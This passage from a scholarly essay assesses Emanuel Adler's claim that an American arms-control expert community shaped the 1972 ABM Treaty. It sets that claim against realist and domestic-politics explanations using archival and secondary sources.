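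Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the expectation that nobody would use nuclear weapons was "somewhat self confirming" and grew stronger every year. His example was a hopeful one, but the ideas of Borden's successors could be self-confirming in a similar way. If two governments both expect to fight a nuclear war, each will buy the forces for one and see the other's purchases as confirming its fears.

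Experts in an imaginary science have unusual freedom because little evidence can contradict them. The absence of a nuclear war is equally consistent with the theory that stable deterrence prevented it and the view that neither side ever meant to attack. It is hard to think of evidence, short of a catastrophe, that would have obliged an arms controller to withdraw from the debate, as Haas's test requires. This arguably strengthens Adler's claim about influence. If evidence could not settle the dispute between Brodie's school and Borden's, something else must explain which one governments followed, though that could have been money or politics as easily as persuasion.

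### Geneva and the *Daedalus* issue

In November and December 1958, experts from five Western and five Eastern countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegations had prepared a technical study of the weapons and how inspectors might monitor them. The Soviet side wanted to discuss political measures, such as cutting troops in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. According to the Norwegian strategist Johan Holst, on whom Adler relied here, the Westerners often expected to "convince the Easterners by logical argument". The conference ended without an agreement.

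The conference helped the Americans much more than it helped relations with Moscow. Wohlstetter, Wiesner and Kistiakowsky all worked on the delegation, so the two factions had to work on the same problem. The problem suited them because studying how to prevent surprise attack leads quickly to the vulnerability of weapons, while studying disarmament leads to inspection and the quarrels that had blocked every negotiation since 1946. They also learned from the conference's failure how little their government had thought about what it wanted from arms control.

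They filled the gap within about two years. Colin Gray, a strategist who was often critical of the field, dated the invention of modern arms control theory to 1958–60. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its Fall 1960 issue to the subject, including Schelling's essay on reciprocal measures. The publisher rushed out an enlarged edition as a book early in 1961, sold all 20,000 copies and printed more, which Adler's source describes as unprecedented for such a specialised work. Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race* followed in 1961. An official who joined the new Kennedy administration that year could learn what arms control was from a weekend's reading, and the main writers on the subject broadly agreed.

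### Posts under Kennedy, and the hotline

Many of those officials already knew the books' ideas from working with the authors. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser. McGeorge Bundy came from Harvard to be national security adviser, and the economist Carl Kaysen became his deputy. Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven went from RAND to the Pentagon, where John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor close to Schelling, also took a senior post. When Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, its first director was William Foster, who had led the American delegation at Geneva. Schelling stayed at Harvard and advised from there.

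The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a small example of how an idea moved from these experts into policy. In his article, Adler drew on William Ury's book *Beyond the Hotline* and on his own interviews. A direct line gives two governments a way to calm the reciprocal fear that Schelling had modelled. Schelling and others suggested one well before 1962, but officials in both capitals saw no great need for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and decode. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct link eight months later, in June 1963.

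This was the kind of shock that Haas thought experts need, and a proposal was ready when it came. It is weaker evidence that the experts were indispensable, because Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, had also campaigned for a hotline since 1960, and the idea did not require game theory. Missile defence is a better test, because the experts' advice there contradicted what most people would think.

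### Persuading McNamara

The first argument against a missile defence was that it would not work. Jack Ruina, an engineer who directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, made this argument about the Army's Nike-Zeus system to Kennedy on the day before Thanksgiving in 1961, with Wiesner and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, in the room. Ruina recalled the meeting in a 1986 interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986*). The system's parts worked very well, and its interceptors could plausibly destroy a single incoming warhead. But a good decoy weighed only a pound or two, so an attacker who gave up 200 pounds of payload could send hundreds of them, and the radars could not distinguish them from warheads in the few minutes available.

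Ruina explained why experience with aircraft was misleading. In the Battle of Britain the defenders shot down perhaps one German bomber in ten on each raid. That was enough, because 100 bombers became 90 on the next raid and 81 on the one after, and no single raid could destroy a city. But if each bomber carries a hydrogen bomb, the attacker doesn't need a second raid. Even a defence that stopped half of 100 bombers would let 50 bombs through.

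The Army's supporters answered that a system costing some $20 billion might save ten or twenty million American lives. Ruina admitted that this was hard to counter. He insisted that his task was to describe what the system could do, without recommending anything. By the end of the discussion Kennedy was plainly not inclined to deploy it. A technical description had in effect settled the policy without any appeal to the theory of stability.

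The two arguments are in tension. If Ruina was right that the enemy could easily defeat a missile defence, the defence would hardly threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate. The arms controllers answered that cautious Soviet planners could not count on the interceptors to miss. Wiesner and York made a broader version of the case in *Scientific American* in October 1964. They wrote that both powers were gaining military strength but losing security, and that no technical solution existed. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon figure, called the article "dirty pool".

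Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, is the most important convert in Adler's account. In 1962 he still spoke publicly of aiming American missiles at Soviet forces and sparing cities, much as Borden had expected. Over the next few years he gave up hope of limiting damage in a nuclear war and came to see the arms race as a process of action and reaction, in which each side's precautions provoke the other's. In 1967 he spoke of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons.

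When the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for a defence against Soviet missiles, the scientists advised President Johnson in person. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), a memorandum on the missile defence decision, lists among those present every science adviser since Sputnik (Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and the incumbent, Donald Hornig), as well as York. York later wrote that Johnson asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy one, and that they all said no.

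Johnson nevertheless approved a system in September 1967. McNamara announced it as a light defence against China, in the same speech in which he warned against the arms race. The planned system, Sentinel, had 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. The experts had persuaded McNamara but failed to prevent the system's approval, although they could claim to have kept it small.

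### The fight in Congress

In June 1968, senators who wanted to withhold funding for missile defence lost by 34 votes to 52, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The Army then began choosing sites near large cities, and residents objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs. Scientists helped them organise and testified in Washington. Michael Brenner, an observer whom Adler cites, credited these witnesses with separating the questions science could answer from those that needed political judgement, and with discrediting the assumption that more arms meant more security.

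President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. Safeguard used the same components, but its first task was to protect American missile silos. Its other purposes were defence against a future Chinese attack and against an accidental launch, according to the Army account *SMDC History* (Lang 2017). Under the arms controllers' own theory, guarding silos was better than guarding cities, but most of them still opposed Safeguard. They doubted that it would work and feared that its radars could later support a defence of the whole country.

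On 6 August 1969 the Senate voted on two amendments. The first, by Margaret Chase Smith, would have stopped all work on Safeguard while allowing research on other systems. It failed on a 50 to 50 tie, one vote short of a majority. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reports that Vice President Spiro Agnew then added an unnecessary vote to make it 50 to 51. The second amendment, against deployment, lost 49 to 51, according to Voteview. In little more than a year the opposition had gone from a clear defeat to a tie. Both amendments left money for research, which is worth noting with Wilson in mind.

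Prominent experts also supported missile defence, although Herman Kahn, who had made his name at RAND, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed the system. Wohlstetter argued for Safeguard, and so did Donald Brennan, who had edited the book version of the *Daedalus* issue. Both had as good a claim as anyone to have founded the community. They could agree with Wiesner that retaliatory forces must survive an attack and still disagree with him about a weapon meant to protect those forces. Defining the community by its opposition to missile defence would exclude some of its founders, but including them makes it harder to explain how a divided group gave the government a clear idea to adopt.

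### How the idea reached Moscow

Soviet leaders started from the opposite view. In November 1964 they paraded what looked like a missile defence interceptor through Moscow, and they were building a system around the city. This supports Adler's argument because it means the Soviet government had not already reached the American position on its own.

American scientists had presented it to their Soviet colleagues ten months before the parade. Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann offered a paper, "Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race", at the Pugwash conference that opened in Udaipur, India, on 27 January 1964. Gell-Mann, who told the story in Web of Stories' *Meeting Millionshchikov*, remembered Kaysen as a third author. As a courtesy, the Americans showed the paper to the Soviet delegation first, and the two groups met over breakfast the next morning. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a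 vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a theory in physics now had to be crazy to be correct, and said the American paper amply met that requirement. He said people stopped him in the streets of Moscow to ask how Soviet science would protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he added that a government that refused to protect them would not get a single vote at the next election.

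Gell-Mann thought the rest of the Soviet delegation were mostly afraid to speak. Yet in *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) names Millionshchikov as one of two senior scientists who later "helped bring their government around to this position". The other was Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme. Both men had the standing to be heard in Moscow. Contacts became more regular after 1965, when the Harvard chemist Paul Doty started a Soviet-American study group on disarmament that met for ten years.

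Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard". He saw the conferences roughly as a way to connect American experts with Soviet ones who could relay their arguments at home, rather than as a source of arguments. He did not claim that the people around the table at Udaipur formed a single transnational community with common beliefs, and the breakfast suggests that they did not.

Three years later, early in 1967, British ministers raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was no more impressed than Millionshchikov had been. According to a record of the talks in the National Security Archive, Kosygin said he fully understood the view that defences lead the other side to build more offensive weapons. But he thought that if every country perfected its defences, nuclear war would become impossible and mankind could live in peace. In another account of the talks, also in the archive,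 he asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He was referring to the American argument that missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

President Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June and had McNamara explain the case over lunch. According to the State Department's summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble and that he would agree with McNamara if the two sides considered the whole arms race. McNamara replied that he had proposed limits on both kinds of weapon. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that two days later Kosygin again objected to discussing only defensive systems, and Johnson again told him that this was not the proposal. Kosygin also said he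 saw little prospect of progress while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. These American records give him a more reasonable position than the story writers often tell, in which he failed to understand an American lecture on stability. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021), for example, describes him as "bemused".

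So Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro may have come as much from bargaining and Vietnam as from disbelief in the theory. The deal he asked for was also closer to the one the two governments eventually made, since the ABM Treaty came with a freeze on offensive missile launchers.

A letter sent that August from Moscow to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, also in the National Security Archive, describes some of the argument on the Soviet side. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak before so many people instead of to Kosygin alone. The lunch had broken up before McNamara finished, and Dobrynin had found him much more convincing in private. Dobrynin added that a diplomat was at a serious disadvantage on this question, because opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that he was unable to dispute. The letter's writer took him to mean the Soviet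 military, and gathered that there had been a long debate inside the government. Haas's theory starts from a situation close to this one. The most readily available experts in Moscow in 1967 were generals, so scientists like Artsimovich and Millionshchikov would have been valuable to anyone who wanted an agreement.

Soviet writing on the subject changed over the following years. Adler pointed to Soviet analysts who quoted American ones, and took much of his evidence from Samuel Payne's study of the Soviet debate over arms talks. Some of these analysts worked at the institute for the study of the United States that Georgi Arbatov founded in 1967, whose journal discussed American strategic concepts in detail. The quotations show that the analysts knew the American arguments, but they are weaker evidence that the analysts were persuaded by them, since an official who already favours a treaty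 may quote the other side's experts to support it. Later evidence from Soviet sources has allowed historians to say more about who persuaded whom.

### A fourth face of hegemony

Adler thought this exchange was unequal. He started from an article by the political scientists Scott James and David Lake on the "faces" of hegemony, the ways a dominant state gets others to do what it wants. It can reward and punish their governments, use its power in world markets to change what groups inside other countries want from their governments, or spread an ideology that makes some policies look legitimate abroad and others not. Adler added a fourth face, in which the leading state's experts supply the concepts that other governments use to think about a problem.

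The United States had done most of the theoretical work, had a large and open literature, and chose the terms on which the talks began. A Soviet analyst who wanted to discuss missile defence with Americans had to learn about second strikes and stability. That vocabulary made some conclusions easier to express than others, so it could influence him without threats or payment. Power and knowledge are therefore hard to separate here, since American ideas may have spread as far as they did because they were American. A realist could take that as a concession. Adler would reply that American power was equally available to Borden's school, which wanted defences, so power alone does not explain which American idea reached Moscow.

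### Necessary but not sufficient

Adler claimed that the community's ideas were necessary for the treaty, but not that they were sufficient. He listed other reasons why Soviet leaders signed. They saw that the Americans were ahead in technology and were about to put several warheads on each missile. They also wanted détente and American acknowledgment as equals, and they hoped to move money into the civilian economy. Scholars who explain the treaty by power and national interest start from much the same list.

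The case that the ideas were necessary is that none of these motives explains a ban on defences in particular. A government that fears it is falling behind might build more interceptors, and one that wants to save money could cut tanks. Somebody had to suggest that two enemies would be safer if each left its cities open to the other's missiles. Kosygin's remarks to the British are probably the best evidence that this was not obvious. He was an intelligent man, trained as an engineer, who could state the American argument accurately and still thought it perverse.

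Ruina's briefing is the best evidence against Adler's account. If defences were expensive and decoys could defeat them, the two governments might have agreed to give them up without accepting any theory about first strikes. Adler would need to show that Soviet leaders accepted the argument about stability as well as the one about cost. This was still disputed years after the treaty. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American negotiating team, maintained in 1978 that Soviet policy accepted mutual deterrence, and Brennan challenged him.

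Adler's description of the result allows for such doubts. He called the arrangement around the ABM Treaty a "prudential regime". He drew on the political theorist Terry Nardin, who distinguishes associations whose members pursue a common purpose from those whose members have different, even incompatible, purposes but accept common rules for living alongside one another. The two governments disagreed about how the world should be, and each expected the other to go on competing, but both wanted to keep the competition from killing everyone. Because a prudential regime depends on its members' caution about a common danger, it can survive a good deal of hostility, but it gives them no reason to stay once they think the danger has passed.

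The Soviet evidence points to three conditions for a government to take up an idea from a rival's experts. The idea has to reach people who can judge it for themselves, and at Udaipur it reached physicists. Those people need enough standing to defend it at home against experts who disagree, which Dobrynin, as a diplomat, felt he lacked. And the country's leaders must already want something the idea would help them get. Kosygin had heard the whole argument by the summer of 1967, but formal talks did not open until November 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles and could negotiate as an equal.

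## The view that power and national interest produced the treaty

Between Kosygin's refusal and the opening of talks, the Soviet Union built up its forces and the United States approved a missile defence of its own. A realist can explain the ABM Treaty by these two changes, without assuming that anyone in Moscow or Washington had learned anything from Schelling.

### Interceptors for missiles

If missile defences had been banned in early 1967, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its system around Moscow, while the United States would have given up only a plan. By late 1969 a ban would also have stopped American interceptors, and Soviet leaders had good reason to expect these to be better than their own. Cameron writes that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) then stalled because Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on missile defences but asked for concessions on offensive missiles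 that Washington would not make.

Nixon was more worried about the offensive missiles. The United States had stopped at 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines, while the Soviet Union was rapidly adding to its land-based force. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that the Soviets had "closed the gap", and he wanted to keep them from pulling ahead. After Vietnam, Congress was unlikely to pay for a matching build-up, but Nixon had a missile defence programme that he could trade. On 20 May 1971, the two governments agreed to sign a treaty on defences together with "certain measures" on offensive arms. In a 2016 chapter for the Stimson Center, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long quote Kissinger as saying later that the Americans got the 1972 agreement only because "we had an ongoing ABM program".

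Each government gave up something to restrain the weapons in which it thought the other was pulling ahead. This trade explains the ban on defences in particular, although Adler's defenders argue that none of the ordinary motives does. Neither government had to believe that leaving its own cities exposed would make it safer.

The freeze on offensive missiles left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, with 1,618 on land against just over 1,050 and up to 950 on submarines against 710. Nixon could accept this because the United States was putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile, a technology known as MIRV. His administration expected to have about 3,200 such warheads when the freeze expired in 1977.

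Because of MIRVs, the two governments also had little to lose by giving up missile defence. An American missile submarine carried 16 missiles, and the Poseidon missile, which entered service in 1971, could carry up to 14 warheads. One submarine could therefore fire as many as 224 warheads, while the treaty allowed only 100 interceptors at each site. Steve Weber, in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990), notes that the Soviet government stopped work on the Moscow system in 1970 at 64 launchers, well short of what American intelligence had expected. The one American site operated only in 1975 and 1976.

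A constructivist would reply that if interceptors could not stop an attack, neither government needed a treaty to limit them, and each should have been glad to let the other waste its money. Both must have thought that defences might matter one day, and what they expected to happen then depended on some theory of nuclear war. But that theory did not have to be Schelling's, because a Soviet general who had never heard of crisis stability would still want his missiles to reach their targets.

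### The superpowers' shared position

Weber took the argument beyond bargaining. In Waltz's theory, states all have the same job, looking after themselves, and differ only in power. Weber agreed that the invention of nuclear weapons did not change this, but argued that the 1960s did, when both superpowers acquired large nuclear arsenals and sophisticated delivery systems. From then on they had a function that no other state shared, which he called "joint custodianship" of the international system. If he is right, their position would have drawn both governments' leaders towards cooperation whoever advised them, and American experts can only have sped up the process.

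Weber relied largely on public sources, including speeches printed in Pravda, the memoirs of Kissinger and of the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, and studies by other scholars. From 1967 to the mid-1970s, Soviet leaders repeatedly told their audiences that growing Soviet strength had made American policy more realistic. These statements fit a structural explanation, but a government might say the same thing at home whatever its real motives.

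Weber also acknowledged that the two governments adjusted to their new position in different ways. Soviet leaders described the Basic Principles Agreement, a 1972 statement on how the two powers should conduct their relations, as the main achievement of détente, and seldom spoke of the ABM Treaty that way. The Americans saw the treaty as the cornerstone and thought the statement of principles hardly mattered. A constructivist can fairly say that the two governments drew different lessons from the same structure, so we cannot tell from structure alone what they would agree on. But the difference is also a problem for Adler, because if Soviet leaders mainly wanted recognition as equals, they may have shared less of the American understanding of missile defence than he thought.

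Weber predicted that cooperation in the 1990s would go further than it had in the 1970s, and further than standard realism would allow. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, fits the prediction because it required large cuts. But the Soviet Union dissolved that December, so the prediction was never fully tested.

Cameron is more specific about the superpowers' shared interest, arguing that their broader aim was to prevent war by protecting an international order that they dominated. He starts from Schelling's 1985 complaint that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s by neglecting the race in technology. If both governments had been pursuing stability, it is strange that they left missile accuracy and the number of warheads on each missile so loosely restricted.

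The superpowers had reasons to worry about the international order. Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. China tested a bomb in 1964, and McNamara listed India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel as countries that might follow. By the late 1960s, allies in both blocs were becoming harder to manage. Cameron sees the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 agreements as parts of one response to these problems. The United States also had to persuade its allies that it would still fight for them, so it kept improving its weapons while it negotiated.

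Most of his evidence is American and comes from declassified papers, such as a State Department study of December 1967, and other historians' archival work. For Soviet motives, he relies on scholars such as Vladislav Zubok, who wrote that Moscow wanted to turn its new military power into diplomatic standing.

The argument explains the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons better than the one on missile defence. Two powers whose main concern was to stay above the rest might have agreed to keep light defences like Sentinel, which could stop a few Chinese missiles but not the thousands the other held. Instead, they agreed to have no national missile defence. Cameron could answer that Congress was turning against such systems anyway, so a light defence was not a realistic option. He also writes that American policymakers only gradually realised, through long diplomatic contact, that Moscow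 shared their anxieties. A constructivist would call that learning, although diplomats did most of it.

### One treaty, several purposes

In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer argued that people support arms control for different reasons because they disagree about what causes wars. Those who blame arms makers and military interests want disarmament, those who blame particular weapons want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want agreements that give peaceful states an advantage. The ABM Treaty came to serve all three groups. Supporters of disarmament embraced it only in the 1980s, when they began to see it as a basis for deep cuts in missiles. In the early 1970s, the contest inside the American government was between those who wanted stability and those who wanted an advantage.

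Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviets could build. They wanted a dozen Safeguard sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted a freeze. By autumn 1969, Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for a dozen sites. They then supported strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites on each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

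Laird and Packard soon regretted it. During the summer, senators seemed willing to fund more sites if the sites protected missile silos, and in 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The American negotiators later reduced this to two for one. The Pentagon then proposed placing thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviets would keep only their site at Moscow. By then Nixon and Kissinger had decided that the Soviets would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed each side two sites.

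The Pentagon still got much of what it wanted. The treaty allowed some testing, did not ban research and had an exit clause, which Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. Adler counted "conditions for withdrawal" among the terms that arms control experts had suggested for agreements. Both accounts may be right, since the experts had thought about many possible treaties. But in this negotiation, the officials who insisted on the exit clause hoped to build defences later.

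Maurer had excellent evidence on Washington, including memoranda in the Nixon and Ford presidential libraries and the State Department's published records. He describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed.

A constructivist can point out that Smith and Rogers were arguing from arms control theory, and that without that theory the Pentagon would have had nobody to compromise with. This is a fair defence of the claim that the experts' ideas were necessary, but Adler's statement that the government selected those ideas as its basis for negotiation is harder to defend. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement might preserve equality at worst and "a U.S. edge at best". Even he had not chosen between stability and advantage, and the government as a whole never did. Nixon and Kissinger found terms that people with opposite hopes could support, because those who wanted stability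 got limits immediately and those who wanted advantage could wait for it.

### Officials who never accepted mutual vulnerability

Green and Long make a broader case, using records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. They argue that American officials kept pursuing counterforce weapons, which can destroy the other side's nuclear forces. A government that accepts mutual vulnerability has little use for such weapons, since it expects both sides to keep the ability to retaliate.

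The technology for counterforce had become much more promising. In the 1960s each missile carried a single warhead, and an attacker needed more than one to be confident of destroying a protected silo, so the attacker would run out of missiles before the victim did. MIRVs reversed this. If a missile carries ten warheads and each silo needs two, one missile can destroy five silos. Over the same period, the typical miss distance of an American missile fell from more than a nautical mile to less than 100 metres. The 1972 freeze on launchers made counterforce easier still, because it limited the number of targets. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a later article by Cameron, points out that Schelling himself recognised this.

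Sometimes civilians, rather than generals and admirals, pressed for these weapons. Green and Long describe civilians in the defense secretary's office pushing for accuracy over the objections of naval engineers, who feared the technical risk and a fight with the Air Force. The civilians thought that a favourable nuclear balance would deter attack, restrain Soviet diplomacy and reassure allies.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, another article by Long and Green, adds a technical reason. They found that American intelligence had become better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed, so Soviet retaliation was perhaps less certain than arms control theory assumed.

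Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), for which he read some 20,000 pages of archival documents, develops the argument at book length. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) assess its evidence in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*. In the roundtable, Charles Glaser objected that the Soviet Union seems to have kept its ability to destroy the United States throughout, and that the American ability to retaliate was never really in doubt. Fiona Cunningham observed that American leaders never explained how an advantage would make Moscow back down if it could still destroy several American cities. The Arms Control Association's review of the book raises a case Green left out. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, and the reviewer concludes that the alert did not affect Soviet leaders in any way.

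These objections mostly concern whether the officials' policy made sense. They do not show that the officials accepted mutual vulnerability, which is what matters for Adler. Still, Green allows that the ABM Treaty may be an exception to his account of arms control in these years, and Adler rested his case on that treaty.

Some of the records also fit constructivism better than realism. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, did not expect the growing vulnerability of American silos to tempt the Soviets to attack, but he wrote to Carter that the perception of Soviet superiority was "unacceptable to us". Nixon told his National Security Council that "appearances matter". Officials who reason this way want accurate missiles partly because they think the missiles will affect what other people believe. Shared beliefs were therefore shaping American interests, as constructivists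 would expect, but these were not the beliefs Adler's experts had been teaching.

### How beliefs change what deals look possible

In an article for the 1992 collection, James Sebenius, a specialist in negotiation, tried to account for both power and ideas. He thought scholars too often treated cooperation as something that either happens or does not, and neglected who gains more from a deal and whether both sides could have had a better one. He also thought it was a mistake to treat power and knowledge as competing explanations, since a negotiator uses both at once.

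Sebenius described an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers who mainly want to recruit enough other people to get their policy adopted. They can do this by changing the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. A government's estimate of that zone depends on what it believes each outcome would bring, so experts who change those beliefs can change the zone.

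An example with invented numbers shows how. Two governments are deciding whether to build missile defences. Each gives its own defence 8 points for the lives it might save and subtracts 5 for the cost. In the middle column of the table, both believe that defences have no effect on the chance of war. In the right-hand column, both believe that every defence makes war more likely, whoever builds it, so each government subtracts 2 points for every defence built. The governments care about the same things in both columns. The table shows one government's scores, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

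| What the two governments do | Both believe defences are harmless | Both believe defences make war likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | 3 | −1 |
| This government builds alone | 3 | 1 |
| Only the other government builds | 0 | −2 |

If both sides believe that defences are harmless, each scores 3 by building them, whatever the other does. A ban would reduce each side's score to 0, so no deal is possible. If both believe that defences make war more likely, each scores 0 under a ban and −1 if both build, so they have a reason to agree. Either could still score 1 by building alone, so each will want ways to catch the other cheating. That would explain why the treaty has so many rules about radars and testing.

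Suppose Ruina was right and a defence would save nobody. Each government would then lose 5 points by building one and gain nothing, so both would give up the idea without a treaty. The cost and weakness of defences alone therefore explain abandoned programmes better than they explain the ABM Treaty, which supports Adler's view. A realist can answer that nobody was sure defences would always be useless, and that the arithmetic in the right-hand column is the same wherever the belief came from. Soviet planners might have acquired it from American physicists, or simply from fear of American engineering.

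Sebenius's question about who gains more also applies here, because the Pentagon's demand for four sites to one was an attempt to take a larger share of a bargain that both sides already wanted. Arms control theory could explain why a low limit might suit both countries, but the equal numbers came more from Nixon and Kissinger's judgement of what Moscow would refuse. Sebenius thought that work on epistemic communities had practically no theory of bargaining. This is a fair criticism of Adler's article, which explains why the two governments might want a treaty much better than it explains why they signed this one.

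### The later fate of the treaties

Adler expected shared understandings to last once governments had built institutions on them, and for a while events supported him. Ronald Reagan began a large research programme on missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and his officials argued that the ABM Treaty permitted the testing of some new technologies. But the United States was still in the treaty when the Soviet Union collapsed.

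The language of stability also lasted, but *Negotiating Primacy* traces how American officials changed what they meant by it. Harold Brown, by then Carter's defense secretary, defended the MX, an accurate new missile with several warheads, as "conducive to stability", partly because it would force the Soviets to spend money protecting their silos. Reagan's officials called large Soviet land-based missiles "destabilising" and played down the ability of American weapons to do the same damage. Soviet negotiators defended something close to Schelling's original idea of stability. In Cameron's view, the American version won, and START I cut the Soviet weapons that most worried Washington while leaving advanced American ones relatively free.

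This is quite good evidence that the idea had reached Moscow, but poor evidence that it was firmly accepted in Washington. A realist would add that the Soviets had obvious reasons to like it. By an American estimate, 75 per cent of their long-range nuclear warheads in 1980 were on land-based missiles, which accurate American weapons could threaten. The United States had 24 per cent of its warheads on such missiles and half on submarines, which are harder to find.

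By the late 1990s, many American conservatives thought that missile defence technology was ready for serious testing, and the small arsenals of hostile states gave them a new reason to want it. President Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty, but Russia refused, and President Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002. Maurer sees the withdrawal as a natural outcome of the original compromise, because the treaty had held back Soviet defences until the United States was ready to build its own. Nixon later admitted that he had meant the treaty to be temporary.

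A constructivist has two replies. The first is that the treaty lasted 30 years, longer than the balance of power that produced it, so habit or conviction must have played some part. The second is that Adler had called it only a prudential regime, which depends on a common danger. The second reply is consistent with his article but weakens the claim about persistence. If an understanding lasts only as long as both governments feel endangered, a realist could have predicted that from the danger alone.

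Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was due to expire on 5 February 2021. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence research institute CSBA, reports that the two governments extended it for five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks. When the extension ran out on 5 February 2026, no other treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

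American strategists had already begun to argue for using the freedom this would give them. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposes putting multiple warheads back on American land-based missiles. It argues that 1,419 deployed warheads are few relative to the combined number of Russian and Chinese targets, and it treats limiting the damage from a nuclear war as a proper aim of American strategy. McNamara had given up that aim in the 1960s. The article's reasoning is much closer to Laird's than to Smith's, though one article is not government policy.

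## The view that domestic politics decides which ideas are heard

American physicists argued against missile defence to their Soviet colleagues in 1964, and McNamara made the same case to Kosygin in 1967, but Moscow accepted a ban only in the early 1970s. Realists attribute the delay to the balance of forces, while other scholars attribute it to who could get advice to Soviet leaders and what those leaders already wanted.

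### Two hurdles for a foreign idea

Thomas Risse-Kappen, a German political scientist, complained in 1994 that research on epistemic communities had not worked out why governments adopt some expert ideas and ignore others. Leaders always have several contradictory proposals to choose from, so the existence of a good idea does not explain its adoption. He argued that foreign experts need a way into the political system and domestic partners who can build a coalition strong enough to carry the policy. How hard each is to get depends on the country's domestic structure, by which he meant its political institutions, the links between state and society, and the values that most people there take for granted.

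Risse-Kappen tested this view on "common security", the idea that in the nuclear age no country can be safe unless its opponent feels safe too. West European peace researchers and social democrats developed the idea in the late 1970s. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, brought it to the Palme commission, an international group of elder statesmen that reported on East-West security in 1982. The commission's Soviet member, Georgi Arbatov, ran his country's institute for the study of the United States. The idea fared very differently in the three countries Risse-Kappen compared.

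| Country | Getting in | What adoption required | What happened to common security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Very hard | The agreement of the top leadership | Gorbachev adopted it by 1986, less than four years after the Palme report |
| West Germany | Fairly hard | A consensus among parties, churches and trade unions | The main parties accepted it by the mid-1980s, after about ten years |
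| United States | Easy | A winning coalition across Congress and the administration | It remained a minority view |

A realist can object that the failing Soviet economy would have forced Gorbachev to seek better relations with the West whatever Bahr had written. Risse-Kappen answered that Gorbachev's two predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced much the same economy, yet under them the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in 1983 and sped up its production of nuclear weapons. So economic decline made a new policy attractive but did not determine what it would be. This is a reasonable answer, though both men were ill and ruled briefly, and Andropov might have changed course as the economic costs grew if he had lived longer.

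Some evidence suggests that Gorbachev took the idea from abroad. He told his party's congress in February 1986 that security between the two superpowers "can only be mutual", which is close to Bahr's wording. He also told Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, that his thinking drew on the Palme report. He may have said this to please his guest, and Risse-Kappen conceded that the remarks could have been self-serving. Risse-Kappen's stronger point was that Gorbachev had shown no firm views on foreign policy before he took office, so he was open to persuasion.

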